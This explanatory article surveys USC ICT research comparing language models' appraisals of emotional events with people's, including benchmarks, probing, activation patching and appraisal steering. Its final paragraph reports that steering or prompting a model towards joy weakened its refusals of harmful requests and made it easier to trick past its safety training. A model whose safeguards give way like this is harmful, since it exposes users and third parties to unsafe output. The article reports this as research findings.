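# How the USC Institute for Creative Technologies tests emotional and social reasoning in language models

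## The institute, appraisal theory and the question being tested

The Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) is a research centre of the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. The US Army sponsors it, and it is best known for its virtual humans, computer-driven characters that talk with people, react to what they do and show emotion. Since 2023, a group there led by the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch has tested how well large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reason about emotion. In the basic test, the researchers give a model a short account of an event, ask how the person in it would judge the situation and feel, and compare the model's answers with people's. Their questions come from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories holding that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of a situation rather than from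 the situation itself.

### An Army centre that needed emotional characters

The USC Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) opened in 1999 on a multi-year Army contract. It describes its founding idea as an experiment in bringing specialists in AI, graphics and immersion together with people from Hollywood and the games industry (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2024). The first agreement was worth $45 million over five years; the second, in 2004, was worth $100 million and was USC's biggest research deal at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Research Grant for USC*. The September 2024 contract is worth $181.3 million over five years, with a five-year option that could raise the total to $362.6 million.

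The military also funds the language-model studies directly. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) acknowledges support from the Army Research Office, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). The experiments have little military content; the dispute in the Air Force-funded paper, for example, is over a refund for a basketball jersey.

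Gratch (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing*, traces the Army training centre's need for a theory of emotion to the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, ICT's first major prototype. In the exercise, a trainee faced virtual humans on a large wrap-around screen and had to make decisions. Unlike a film director, the developers could not script every emotional reaction in advance, because a trainee might do something unexpected and the characters would still have to respond in a way that made sense. The software therefore needed a general way to work out which emotion fits a situation.

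Gratch and his colleague Stacy Marsella built one, called EMA (short for Emotion and Adaptation), which combined two psychological theories. Appraisal theory determined which emotion a character should have. Coping theory, which concerns what people do about an emotional situation, determined how the emotion would then affect the character's thinking, including irrational effects such as wishful thinking. Gratch reports that agents with emotional mechanisms behaved more adaptively than agents that relied on deliberation alone, but his retrospective describes his own work and gives no figures for this. EMA's designers built appraisal theory into it by hand, whereas a language model would have to learn to reason that way from text, so researchers have to test whether it does.

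In those years the group also studied how people respond to artificial emotion. In experiments on rapport, people told a virtual human more about themselves when it nodded, shifted its gaze and made small sounds of acknowledgement at the right moments. In another study, soldiers disclosed more sensitive information to an artificial interviewer than to a human clinician. The same programme also led to experiments on negotiation.

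Gratch directed both ICT's virtual human research and its Affective Computing Group. Affective computing is the attempt to make machines recognise, interpret or simulate emotion. Ala Tak, one of Gratch's doctoral students, is the first author of the early papers on emotional reasoning. *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) is about how language models "perceive and process human emotions". James Hale, another of Gratch's doctoral students, works on disputes and their mediation.

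This group has recently split across two universities. Gratch announced on his web page, *Emotion and Virtual Human Research*, that he would move to Vanderbilt University in autumn 2026, and the September 2026 paper with Hale lists him there and Hale at USC. *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, October 2026) still describes ICT as an Army research centre, now under both USC's engineering school and its School of Computing and AI. Virtual-human work continues there under Skip Rizzo, whose latest project, a conversational guide to veterans' benefits and services, is only distantly related to testing whether a model understands emotions such as despair. Mohammad Soleymani's Intelligent Human Perception Lab does more closely related work. Its researchers model people's emotional states from several kinds of signal at once, according to Joo's *Modeling Social Dynamics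 in Human Interaction*. It is not clear who leads the Affective Computing Group after Gratch.

### How appraisals separate one emotion from another

Two fans are watching their football team lose by two goals with twenty minutes left. They care equally about the result and dislike the score equally. One feels hope because she has seen the team come back before and thinks it may do so again, while the other despairs because he is sure it will lose. Since the event is the same for both, it can't explain the difference in their emotions on its own. Appraisal theory attributes that difference to one judgement, about how things are likely to turn out.

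Psychologists call each such judgement an appraisal variable and measure it with a rating scale. *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* (Tak and Gratch, 2023) used seven of them, in wording that the psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus published in 1990. The fans would be asked roughly these questions. How important is this to you? How consistent is it with what you wanted? How far are you responsible for it? How far is someone else responsible for it? Do you expect it to turn out as you wish? Could you influence it? Could you deal with it emotionally? On a scale from 1 to 9, the two fans would give much the same answers to most of these but differ on the fifth, whether they expect it to turn out as they wish.

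Appraisal theory also distinguishes guilt from sadness by how responsible people think they are for what happened. Suppose a team loses on a missed penalty. The striker who missed it and a defender who watched from the halfway line both wanted to win, and neither can now change the result. If they differ only in that the striker rates their own responsibility as high and the defender rates theirs as low, the theory predicts guilt in the striker and sadness in the defender. If the defender blames the referee, the rating of someone else's responsibility rises and anger becomes more likely.

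The theories differ in how they distinguish emotions and in which variables they use. Tak and Gratch, summarising them in 2024, separate anger from sadness by control, so that a setback produces anger in someone who feels able to act and sadness in someone who feels powerless. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) describes the psychologist Klaus Scherer's scheme, which has four broad groups of variables: whether the event is relevant, what it implies, whether the person can cope with it, and whether it fits the person's values. Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth had earlier proposed six dimensions. The data sets that the ICT group has used contain between seven and 38 variables, and many of the 38 correlate so strongly that ten capture most of the information.

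Despite these differences, appraisal theories share a testable claim, which researchers call appraisal equivalence. If only the appraisals matter, two events that look nothing alike should produce the same emotion whenever people appraise them in the same way. Tak and Gratch tested this on GPT-4 by replacing a coin-flipping game with the board game Battleship, keeping the stakes and the state of play parallel.

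### The component approach

A language model can name the right emotion just by associating words. "Funeral" often appears near "sad" in text, and a model that had learned only such associations would do well on many stories. Testing each step between event and emotion separately makes this easier to spot. The conference paper *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* divides the reasoning into appraisal derivation (from the situation to the appraisals), the derivation of affect and its intensity (from the appraisals to an emotion of some strength), and consequent derivation (from the emotion to what it leads to).

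The coin game is a good example for all three. Two players take turns flipping a coin, and the first to reach four heads wins. You have no heads, your opponent has two, it is your turn, and you are playing for a lot of money.

Tak and Gratch first asked the model to appraise this position by rating, from 1 to 100, how important winning was, how likely it was and how much control the player had. A sensible reply would rate winning as important, because of the money, and rather unlikely. It should rate control close to zero, because a coin toss decides the outcome.

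The same prompt also asked for ratings of hope, fear, joy, sadness and anger. The strength of each emotion matters as much as which emotions are present. According to appraisal theory, a threat to an important goal causes more fear than a threat to a trivial one, so raising the stakes while keeping the score the same should raise the fear rating. In a companion study of written memories, the researchers examined the step from appraisal to emotion with regression, a statistical method that estimates how well some ratings predict others. They fitted one set of equations to people's ratings and another to each model's. A model could misjudge a situation and still connect its own appraisals to emotions much as people do, or the reverse, and the separate equations help the researchers tell these two faults apart.

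The last step is coping. A player who is behind cannot influence the coin, so they cannot cope by changing the situation. They can only change how they relate to it, for instance by deciding that the money never mattered much. The researchers looked for this by checking whether players' ratings of the importance of winning shifted with the score, as they would if a losing player were backing away from the goal. Using the same rating as an appraisal at the start and as evidence of coping at the end avoids a separate measure, but leaves some doubt about what a shift means. Two of the seven appraisal questions also have "coping" in their names, but they ask how confident people are that they could cope, not what they then do.

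For these steps, the theory predicts that the pleasantness of an emotion depends on whether the event suits the person's goals, its level of arousal on how much the event matters, and the feeling of dominance on perceived control. In people's ratings of their own memories, Tak and Gratch found the first link and a weak version of the second, but not the third. The feeling of dominance was instead associated with getting what one wanted. A model marked against the theory would have lost points on dominance for answering as people do. The ICT studies therefore mark models mainly against human ratings, which raises the question of whose ratings to use.

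### The person in the event or the people reading about it

Psychologists have long disagreed about what appraisal theory explains. On one view, which Tak and Gratch associate with Lazarus, it describes the mechanism that produces emotions, so the fan despairs because he has judged the match lost. On the other, it is a folk theory that describes how onlookers explain someone else's feelings, whatever actually caused them. Both views could be true. Gratch's group contributed to the second. His student Celso de Melo studied how people read a partner's face in games of trust and betrayal, and from this developed a theory of "reverse appraisal", in which an observer works backwards from the expression to infer what the other person thinks of the situation.

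The disagreement determines which rating a test should treat as the right answer. If the aim is to predict how an event affects the person in it, the right answer is that person's own rating, called a self-report. If the aim is to capture how people explain one another, it is an observer rating, given by someone who has only read about the event. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other on the same story.

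One public collection of event descriptions, crowd-enVENT, contains both kinds of rating. As *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) explains, online workers described an event that had caused them a given emotion and rated their appraisals of it on 21 variables. Other workers then read the texts and tried to reconstruct the emotion and the ratings. One contributor wrote about organizing a funeral service for an aunt. Most readers inferred sadness, but the contributor had felt proud. Their appraisals of control also differed, as the contributor felt in control of the event and the readers who inferred sadness assumed the opposite.

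To compare the two standards, Tak and Gratch measured agreement between authors and the average of their readers over 1,200 descriptions, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.81 on whether the event was pleasant, 0.68 on the author's own responsibility, 0.48 on the author's control over events, and 0.12 on whether the author could accept the consequences. The choice of standard therefore matters little for some appraisals but a great deal for others, particularly those that depend on what the person is like. Readers also disagreed among themselves, so their average is more stable than any one reader's judgment.

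Authors' reports of their own feelings and observers' judgments are both imperfect standards. People remember intense events better than mild ones and may misreport feelings from long ago, and in crowd-enVENT each author started from an emotion that the researchers had assigned. Observers have to predict someone's feelings from a sentence or two. Tak and Gratch say the choice of standard depends on the use: a program that writes stories can go by what most people would assume, but one meant for therapy has to get the individual right. They found that GPT-4's answers were closer to the average reader's than to the author's. Whether that counts as a success depends on the use. The finding also does not settle the older argument about human emotion, because a folk theory can be correct.

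### Reasoning about emotion and having it

This research concerns what a model can infer about people. The wording of some tests obscures this. The coin-game prompt, for example, asks the model "How much do you feel hope?" But the researchers took that wording from a study of human players and scored the model's reply by how closely it resembled theirs. A model could match the players' answers without feeling anything. The institute's own publicity is less precise. *Three Decades of Thinking with Machines* introduces Tak's research with the question of what it means for an AI to feel, then more accurately describes it as mapping emotional reasoning inside language models.

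Other researchers are using different evidence to study whether models have emotions. The AI company Anthropic reported finding 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude that influence what the model writes. It concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour like those of a person under an emotion's influence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the findings but interprets them as evidence of emotion concepts, which fall short of complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), by psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, finds the evidence mixed. The psychologists argue that Claude's representations change its output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that mark emotion in animals and people. EMA's designers did intend its emotions to direct attention and the choice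 of actions. The ICT tests of language models cover only reasoning about emotion, such as whether a model can work out why one fan still hopes and the other has given up.

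## Comparing models' answers with people's

The ICT group published its first comparison of people's answers with language models' in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that ChatGPT then ran on. A 2024 paper used GPT-4 again, and a 2025 paper added Google's Gemini 2.0. All of these models are now old, but other groups have since tested models from 2025 and 2026 with similar questions.

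### Thirty-five memories and a coin game

The first study in *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* used 35 accounts people had written of emotional events in their own lives. The writers had also answered the seven appraisal questions about these events and named the emotions they felt. One described the death of a grandfather who had seemed well when the writer left for the United States. The researchers gave each model the same accounts and questions, then asked it for up to four emotions that someone in the situation would be likely to feel.

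For 28 of the 35 stories (80%), at least one of GPT-3.5's words matched one of the author's. GPT-4 matched on 27 (77%). The researchers accepted different forms of a word ("angry" for "anger") but not near-synonyms ("fear" for "scared"). That rule was strict, but the models always used all four guesses, while the authors gave 2.3 words on average, which made a match easier. The first guess alone matched in 43% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 37% for GPT-4. The supplement to the conference paper, which reports these figures, doesn't estimate how often a fixed list of common emotion words would match by chance.

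Word matching ignores near misses, so the researchers also placed the words on scales of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal and dominance. On valence, both models' words correlated with the authors' at nearly 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Results on the other two scales depended on the method. When the researchers placed words according to which other words appear near them in a large body of text, dominance had the lowest correlation, at 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for GPT-4. When they used a dictionary of emotion scores, arousal had the lowest. The safest conclusion is that the models could tell good experiences from bad ones.

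The second study gave each model the coin game about 1,500 times, with three levels of stakes and five states of play, from already lost to already won. Higher stakes should have produced stronger emotions, but they had no detectable overall effect on GPT-3.5's ratings of hope and little effect on its ratings of fear, joy or sadness. GPT-4's fear ratings did depend heavily on the stakes. The models also made basic errors. They gave implausible odds of winning for games that were already over, and sometimes gave a noncommittal 50 or all zeros.

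The models also got coping wrong, as neither one's ratings of the importance of winning shifted with the score the way people's did. GPT-4's ratings depended almost entirely on the stakes, so it rated winning a lot of money as important whether the player was ahead, behind or finished. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.99 for the stakes and 0.04 for the state of play.

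The researchers then added a reminder that finished games were over and a request not to evade the questions with answers such as 50. GPT-4's importance ratings came closer to people's, and the effect of the state of play rose to 0.18. GPT-3.5's ratings now depended almost entirely on the state of play (0.98) and hardly at all on the stakes (0.02). The stakes still had no overall effect on its hope ratings. The rewording therefore fixed part of the coping pattern in GPT-4 but not the problem with intensity in GPT-3.5. Because the researchers adjusted the prompt step by step until the answers changed, even the better result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would handle a question that nobody had tuned.

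*Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* gives other examples of this sensitivity. When the prompt gave the stakes in dollars, from $1 to $1 million, the answers became almost random. Asking GPT-4 the appraisal questions one at a time changed its ratings of other people's responsibility and of both kinds of ability to cope, although shuffling the questions changed no single rating reliably. Appraisal equivalence predicts the same pattern in the Battleship and coin games, but the patterns differed. In Battleship, the state of play had a large effect (0.83, against 0.18 with coins) on how important GPT-4 rated winning. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because the researchers also reworded the questions and Battleship leaves some room for skill.

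Stacy Marsella, who built EMA with Gratch, found a related weakness with two other colleagues in 2023. They gave GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models stressful scenarios that unfolded in stages. Some scenarios gave the person more control than others. According to the abstract of *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, on Northeastern Global News, the models' appraisals and coping changed over time much as people's do, but their answers did not differ along key appraisal dimensions as theory and human data predict.

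### Sorting stories by emotion

Real memories are hard to score because the people who wrote them know things that the text leaves out. In 2024, Tak and Gratch instead used 200 short stories that the researchers Skerry and Saxe had written to evoke 20 emotions. In one, a student can't answer half the questions on a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings, and the section leader then refuses to raise her grade. None of the stories mentions the character's reaction. GPT-4 rated each story eight times on the 38 appraisal variables that human readers had used.

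Tak and Gratch then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to recover the intended emotion from the ratings alone. With ten of the appraisals, it was right 45.8% of the time on people's ratings and 94.5% of the time on GPT-4's. With the full set, the figures were 56.6% and 99.7%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Readers who chose a label directly picked the intended one 65% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy on people's ratings does not measure how well people recognise emotions.

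The gap may well exaggerate GPT-4's advantage. The researchers set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so its eight ratings of a story were nearly identical. If six of them went into the classifier's training data and two into its test data, the classifier could get those two right by matching them to the six it had already seen with the answer, without learning what stories about guilt, for example, have in common. Ratings from different people vary more, so they are harder to match in this way. The usual remedy is to keep all the ratings of a story together, in either the training data or the test data. Tak and Gratch do not describe how they divided the data, though they do remark that GPT-4 is "essentially a single rater with some random noise".

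The correlations avoid this problem because the researchers averaged each story's ratings first. GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at 0.95 for pleasantness and above 0.75 for eight of the other nine appraisals. The exception was whether the emotion concerned something that had already happened (0.53), which the human readers also seem to have disagreed about. GPT-4 attributed much more surprise to the characters than people did, and its ratings were more often at the ends of the scales.

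A test of whether models separate emotions more sharply than people do should count each story only once. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University ran such a test for *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which they have since updated with newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their benchmark, CoRE, contains 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine being in the scenarios and rate 17 appraisals. A classifier given one profile of these ratings per scenario scored 0.26 on people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models', where 1 is perfect. The models therefore separated emotions more sharply than people did, as Tak and Gratch found, but the test did not reproduce their near-perfect score.

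Tak and Gratch think the sharper separation suggests that GPT-4 is more consistent with appraisal theory than individual people are, while the Penn State researchers regard it as a loss of human variety. One person's guilt can involve quite different appraisals from another's, but the models gave the various guilt scenarios similar profiles, and models from different companies agreed with one another more closely than groups of people did. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the most capable models in the test, varied least within an emotion. This consistency would help someone who wants to label thousands of texts in the same way, but it is less helpful to a user who wants advice about an unusual kind of guilt.

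These results call for some caution, partly because the CoRE prompt named the emotion ("and you felt guilt"), which invites a stereotyped answer. When the researchers removed the name, the models' categories became less sharp but were still sharper than people's. The models also took the scenario to be about a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time, whereas the sorting of the crafted stories was near-perfect. GPT-4o also drafted many of the scenarios. People checked all of them and replaced some, but the scenarios may still reflect how GPT-4o typically depicts an emotion such as guilt.

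### The author and the average reader

Skerry and Saxe's characters were invented, so nobody could say how they had really felt. To compare GPT-4 with people who could, Tak and Gratch used the 1,200 crowd-enVENT descriptions that have ratings from both the author and five readers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic behind the author and reader figures in the previous section. It compares the disagreement between ratings of the same text with the disagreement one would expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the text:

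alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On pleasantness, alpha between GPT-4 and the average reader was 0.911, so about 9% of the chance disagreement remained. Between GPT-4 and the author it was 0.803, which leaves about 20%. GPT-4 was clearly closer to the readers. Yet the average reader matched the author hardly better than GPT-4 did, at 0.813. Other appraisals show a similar pattern at lower levels of agreement:

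| Appraisal | Author and average reader | Author and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Among the readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.743 |
| Own responsibility | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.583 |
| Own control | 0.481 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.419 |
| Anticipated consequences | 0.295 | 0.158 | 0.352 | 0.227 |
| Accepted consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.092 |

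GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. The exception was whether the author could accept the consequences, on which there was little agreement among GPT-4, the readers and the author. On six appraisals, GPT-4 matched the author slightly better than the average reader did. It trailed the average reader most on whether the author had anticipated the consequences.

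Part of this result comes from averaging. The average of five readers' ratings is steadier than the author's single rating, so most sensible raters would agree with it more closely. GPT-4, like the readers, had only the text to go on, so its ratings could have been closer to the authors' than to the readers' only if the descriptions held clues to the author's view that readers tended to miss. "Average observer" is a fair description of GPT-4's answers, but any other result would have been surprising.

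Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, compared how well GPT-4 and individual readers predicted the ratings given by each text's author. On a five-point scale, the typical error was 1.45 points for GPT-4 and 1.57 for a single reader. A majority vote among five readers reduced the error to 0.99, while a vote among five GPT-4 runs reduced it only to 1.12. Five people probably notice different things, whereas five runs of one model are more likely to repeat the same mistakes. A project that can afford five readers for each text will predict the author's ratings more accurately with them than with GPT-4.

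GPT-4 and the human readers had little text to work from, since about 800 of the 1,200 texts are no longer than 100 characters, roughly one sentence. Ruder and colleagues found that both did better on longer texts, up to about 400 or 500 characters, after which the improvement levelled off.

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, collected longer accounts, averaging about 95 words, and tested newer models on them. A thousand people described a recent event, explained how they had seen it, rated 22 appraisals and chose any number of emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each did the same from the text alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 again predicted the writers' appraisals slightly better than a single observer did, with errors of 0.357 and 0.365 against 0.389, where 1 is the full width of the scale. They were also better at picking the writers' negative emotions.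 They did worse than the observers on positive emotions, by the benchmark's main measure of overlap. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the six models on this measure, with 0.556, while the observers scored 0.615. The models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration.

### Control, power and personality

The six models in CAREBench had the most difficulty with accountability, certainty and control. Models had already struggled with control in the third ICT paper, *Aware Yet Biased* (Tak, Gratch and Scherer, 2025). Tak, Gratch and Scherer tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 descriptions of emotional events that English, French and German speakers had written about their own lives. Tak reports in his essay on the paper that both models predicted joy and anger well but struggled with shame, fear and irritation. English prompts worked equally well for the French and German texts. The models did little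 better than chance on appraisals of control and power, which concern how far people felt able to influence events or cope with them.

That is much worse than GPT-4's result on crowd-enVENT, where its agreement with authors about their own control was 0.43, compared with 0.48 for the average reader. The newer corpus has only the author's rating for each event, so there are no readers' ratings to help check whether the texts contained enough information. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that missing information is part of the problem. Most models' control ratings improved when the researchers gave them the author's own explanation of how much control the author had. But when the models wrote the explanations themselves, five of the six rated appraisals less accurately than they had from the story alone.

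The second study in *Aware Yet Biased* tested whether the models' errors leaned in a consistent direction. It used a corpus designed to bring out individual differences in how people appraise events. The reasoning is roughly that if people who feel powerless tend to rate their control as low, and a model also gives low control ratings, then the model appraises events as a powerless person would. Both models' answers fitted those of someone agreeable and emotionally competent, but with low power, low life satisfaction and little confidence in their abilities.

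Tak worries that a chatbot with this bias could reinforce the pessimism of users who already feel helpless, for instance in therapy. The studies did not test for this harm, and his essay gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell how closely the models fit the profile. The near-chance results on control also make the profile harder to interpret. A model that cannot accurately estimate how much control someone felt may default to a middling or low answer, which could look much like pessimism.

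The researchers also tried adding personality information to the prompt. This moved some answers closer to those of people with the personality described, but the same information affected GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 differently. Sun and colleagues gave four smaller models profiles of the observers, including their demographics and personality scores, and checked whether the models' average ratings came closer to the observers'. The average error fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for Qwen 3.5 but rose from 0.82 to 0.90 for Llama 3.1. Written reasoning about the event reduced the error in all four models. Even then, the models were little better than chance at identifying which appraisals people would disagree about. A model that answers like the average observer is therefore a limited substitute for a varied group of people.

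In CoRE, giving the models a nationality barely changed the structure of their emotion categories. Giving them personality traits made the categories less distinct, but the traits with the largest effect also moved the models' answers further from people's ratings and from what appraisal theory predicts.

Tak left open whether the biases come from the text models first learn from or the later training that turns them into assistants. *Too Categorical to be Human* partly answers this question for the sharpness of the categories, using Olmo 3, a family of small open models that researchers can examine at several stages of training. Variety within each emotion was already low after the first stage. The separation between emotions grew most during a middle stage with a lot of reasoning material, and the later training changed neither much. The low-power profile concerns the direction of the answers,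 not their variety, and could have a different origin.

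## Intervening inside the models

Suppose someone writes that they forgot a close friend's birthday. A model answers that the writer feels guilty, and rates the event as unpleasant and the writer's responsibility as high. It may have judged pleasantness and responsibility first and derived guilt from them, as appraisal theory proposes. But it could also have linked "forgot" and "birthday" directly to "guilt" and then filled in the ratings that usually go with guilt. Both processes produce the same answers, so comparing those answers with people's ratings can't show which process the model used.

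Intervening inside a model means examining and changing its internal calculations, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4 or Gemini. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They did their most detailed work on the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, to save computing time.

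The prompt gave two labelled examples (the birth of a first child as joy and the death of a dog as sadness), then an event from crowd-enVENT, and the model had to supply the emotion as its next word. Llama 3.2 1B rarely chose the author's word when it could use any word, so the researchers compared only the scores it gave to the collection's 13 labels. With this method, the models matched the author about 40% of the time or more, compared with roughly 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing.

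### Reading emotion from the hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one with a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, the list has 2,048 numbers, and 16 layers update it in turn. Within each layer, attention units bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's result separately. Tak and colleagues focused on the last token of the prompt because the model predicts the next token from its hidden state.

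A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts one kind of information from the hidden state. For each emotion, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the emotion with the highest score. Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer and tested it on events it had not seen. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes' accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off. In the other models, it rose similarly and levelled off from around the middle layers.

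A small neural network did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers, so some information about the emotion is present before layer 10 in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. For instance, the hidden state for a story about a funeral may contain traces of the topic, and a probe could predict sadness from those.

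### Moving an emotion from one story to another

Activation patching tests whether the model relies on the information. The researchers take one story that the model labels as guilt and another that it labels as sadness. They run the model on the guilt story and save the activations, the numbers that a chosen component produces. They then run it on the sadness story, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes to guilt, the saved activations were enough to determine which emotion the model chose.

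Replacing the whole hidden state had no effect in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and usually worked from about layer 10 onwards. Success in the late layers is unsurprising because the last token's hidden state by then holds nearly everything that determines the answer. Replacing the attention outputs was more informative, because it worked mainly at layers 9 to 11 and not in the final layers. Replacing the feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues infer that attention in these few layers gathers emotional information from the story and that the feed-forward networks then process it. The attention patterns fit this account because layer 9 is the first in which the last token draws on the emotionally important words.

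The researchers also disabled components by replacing their outputs with zeros or random numbers. Accuracy fell clearly when they disabled attention at layer 10, but hardly changed when they disabled it in later layers. When they changed the task to naming the first word of the text, the final layers mattered most. The importance of the middle layers therefore depends on the task, not only on the question format.

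The evidence is less precise than "layers 9 to 11" suggests. To compare models, the researchers replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at once, which is nearly a third of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B, and replacing fewer layers worked less often. Still, the effect in that model peaked at layer 10 whether they replaced one, three or five layers, and in the other nine models it also peaked around the middle.

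### Steering along an appraisal direction

Patching changes the emotion a model predicts but doesn't show whether appraisals were involved, so Tak and colleagues trained another set of probes to predict the authors' appraisal ratings. Each probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state along it raises the predicted rating. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the hidden state while the model is running.

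The difficulty is that appraisal directions overlap. Events that make people angry tend to be both unpleasant and someone else's fault, so a push towards pleasantness may also lower the predicted responsibility of other people. Nobody could then tell which of the two had changed the emotion. The researchers dealt with this by removing the shared part of the direction before using it:

z = v − Pv

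new x = x + β · z ÷ |z|

Here x is the hidden state and v is the direction for the target appraisal. Pv is the closest match to v built from the other appraisals' directions, and z is what remains of v after subtracting Pv. Dividing z by its length, |z|, means that β alone sets the strength of the intervention. A negative β lowers the appraisal.

In a made-up example with two appraisals, the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1). The direction for other people's responsibility is (1, 0), and the direction for pleasantness is (−3, 4). The part of the pleasantness direction that lies along the responsibility direction is (−3, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 4), which is (0, 1) when scaled to length one. With β set to 2, adding twice this vector moves the hidden state to (2, 3).

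Reading an appraisal from the hidden state means multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in the probe and adding the products (a real probe also adds a constant). The pleasantness reading has risen from −2 to 6, while the responsibility reading is still 2. A push of the same size along the original pleasantness direction would have moved the hidden state to (0.8, 2.6) and lowered the responsibility reading to 0.8.

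At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found these changes in the model's answers:

| Pleasantness | Other people's responsibility | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Not steered | Joy, pride |
| Lowered | Not steered | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Not steered | Raised | Anger |
| Not steered | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy |
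| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger |

The paper's main text reports a rise in pride, while a caption reports a rise in joy. The appendix shows that these results come from two different interventions, and the one that increased pride also reduced other people's responsibility. The main text omits this, so it seems to contradict the caption. Both results fit appraisal theory, since people are proud of good things they brought about themselves. Answers also changed sensibly with predictability, moving from pride to surprise when the researchers made events both pleasant and less predictable.

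The same interventions worked badly elsewhere in the model. Raising pleasantness in the early layers reduced joy and pride, and steering in the late layers had little effect. Tak and colleagues' explanation for the late layers is that the appraisal directions are nearly at right angles to the emotion directions by the final layer, so moving along one hardly affects the other. Their explanation for the early layers is less settled. They suggest that later layers overwrite the change and that the linear structure has not yet formed, although they found the closest match between appraisal and emotion directions in those same early layers.

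### Causes or correlates

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may merely correlate with emotions inside the model, or that the emotion may produce the appraisal. Steering does not rule out either possibility, because the correction removes the overlap between pleasantness and the other appraisals but not its overlap with the emotions. At layer 9, the pleasantness direction may still point partly towards joy, so steering along it could raise joy directly. The combined interventions have the same weakness, because pride is associated with low responsibility of others in the probes' training data.

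Timing doesn't settle the matter either. If the model worked out appraisals first, one might expect the appraisal signal to level off before the emotion signal, but in Llama 3.2 1B both level off around layer 10. It would help to raise one appraisal and then ask the model to rate the event on that appraisal and several others, but the researchers recorded only the emotion label.

All the experiments also used only events where the model and the author agreed, at least 2,700 for each model. That is a reasonable way to study a mechanism when it works, but it leaves out most of the collection for a model with 40% accuracy. It also leaves out the model's mistakes, so the results can't explain why larger models misjudge people's sense of control. Probing and patching gave similar results in all ten models, but the researchers tested appraisal steering only on Llama 3.2 1B.

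The experiments measured a choice among 13 one-word labels, so they could not have detected whether steering damages facts or grammar. Tak (2025) nevertheless writes in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)* that steering changes only the emotional framing and leaves both intact, which would be useful for an empathetic chatbot or a legal assistant with a neutral tone.

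### From one-word labels to whole replies

The group tested longer answers later that year. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make four models express an emotion or a personality trait. They compared steering with further training and with asking for it in the prompt. They steered emotions directly, not through appraisals. GPT-4o judged which emotion the free-text answers expressed and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

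Prompting generally worked best. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B expressed the intended emotion in 87.3% of its free-text answers, with a fluency of 4.6. Strong steering in every layer raised the success rate to 92.4% but cut fluency to 2.4. Steering in two of the 32 layers, 16 and 17, kept fluency at 4.3 and succeeded 74.6% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that the middle layers matter most, though here the model was expressing an emotion rather than inferring someone else's. Steering did, however, give finer control over how strong the emotion was.

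When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards joy, the model refused fewer harmful requests and was easier to trick into ignoring its safety training. Prompting for joy weakened its safety in the same way. Anger made its language more toxic but made it slightly better at protecting private information. With either emotion, the model was less likely to correct a false statement in a question.

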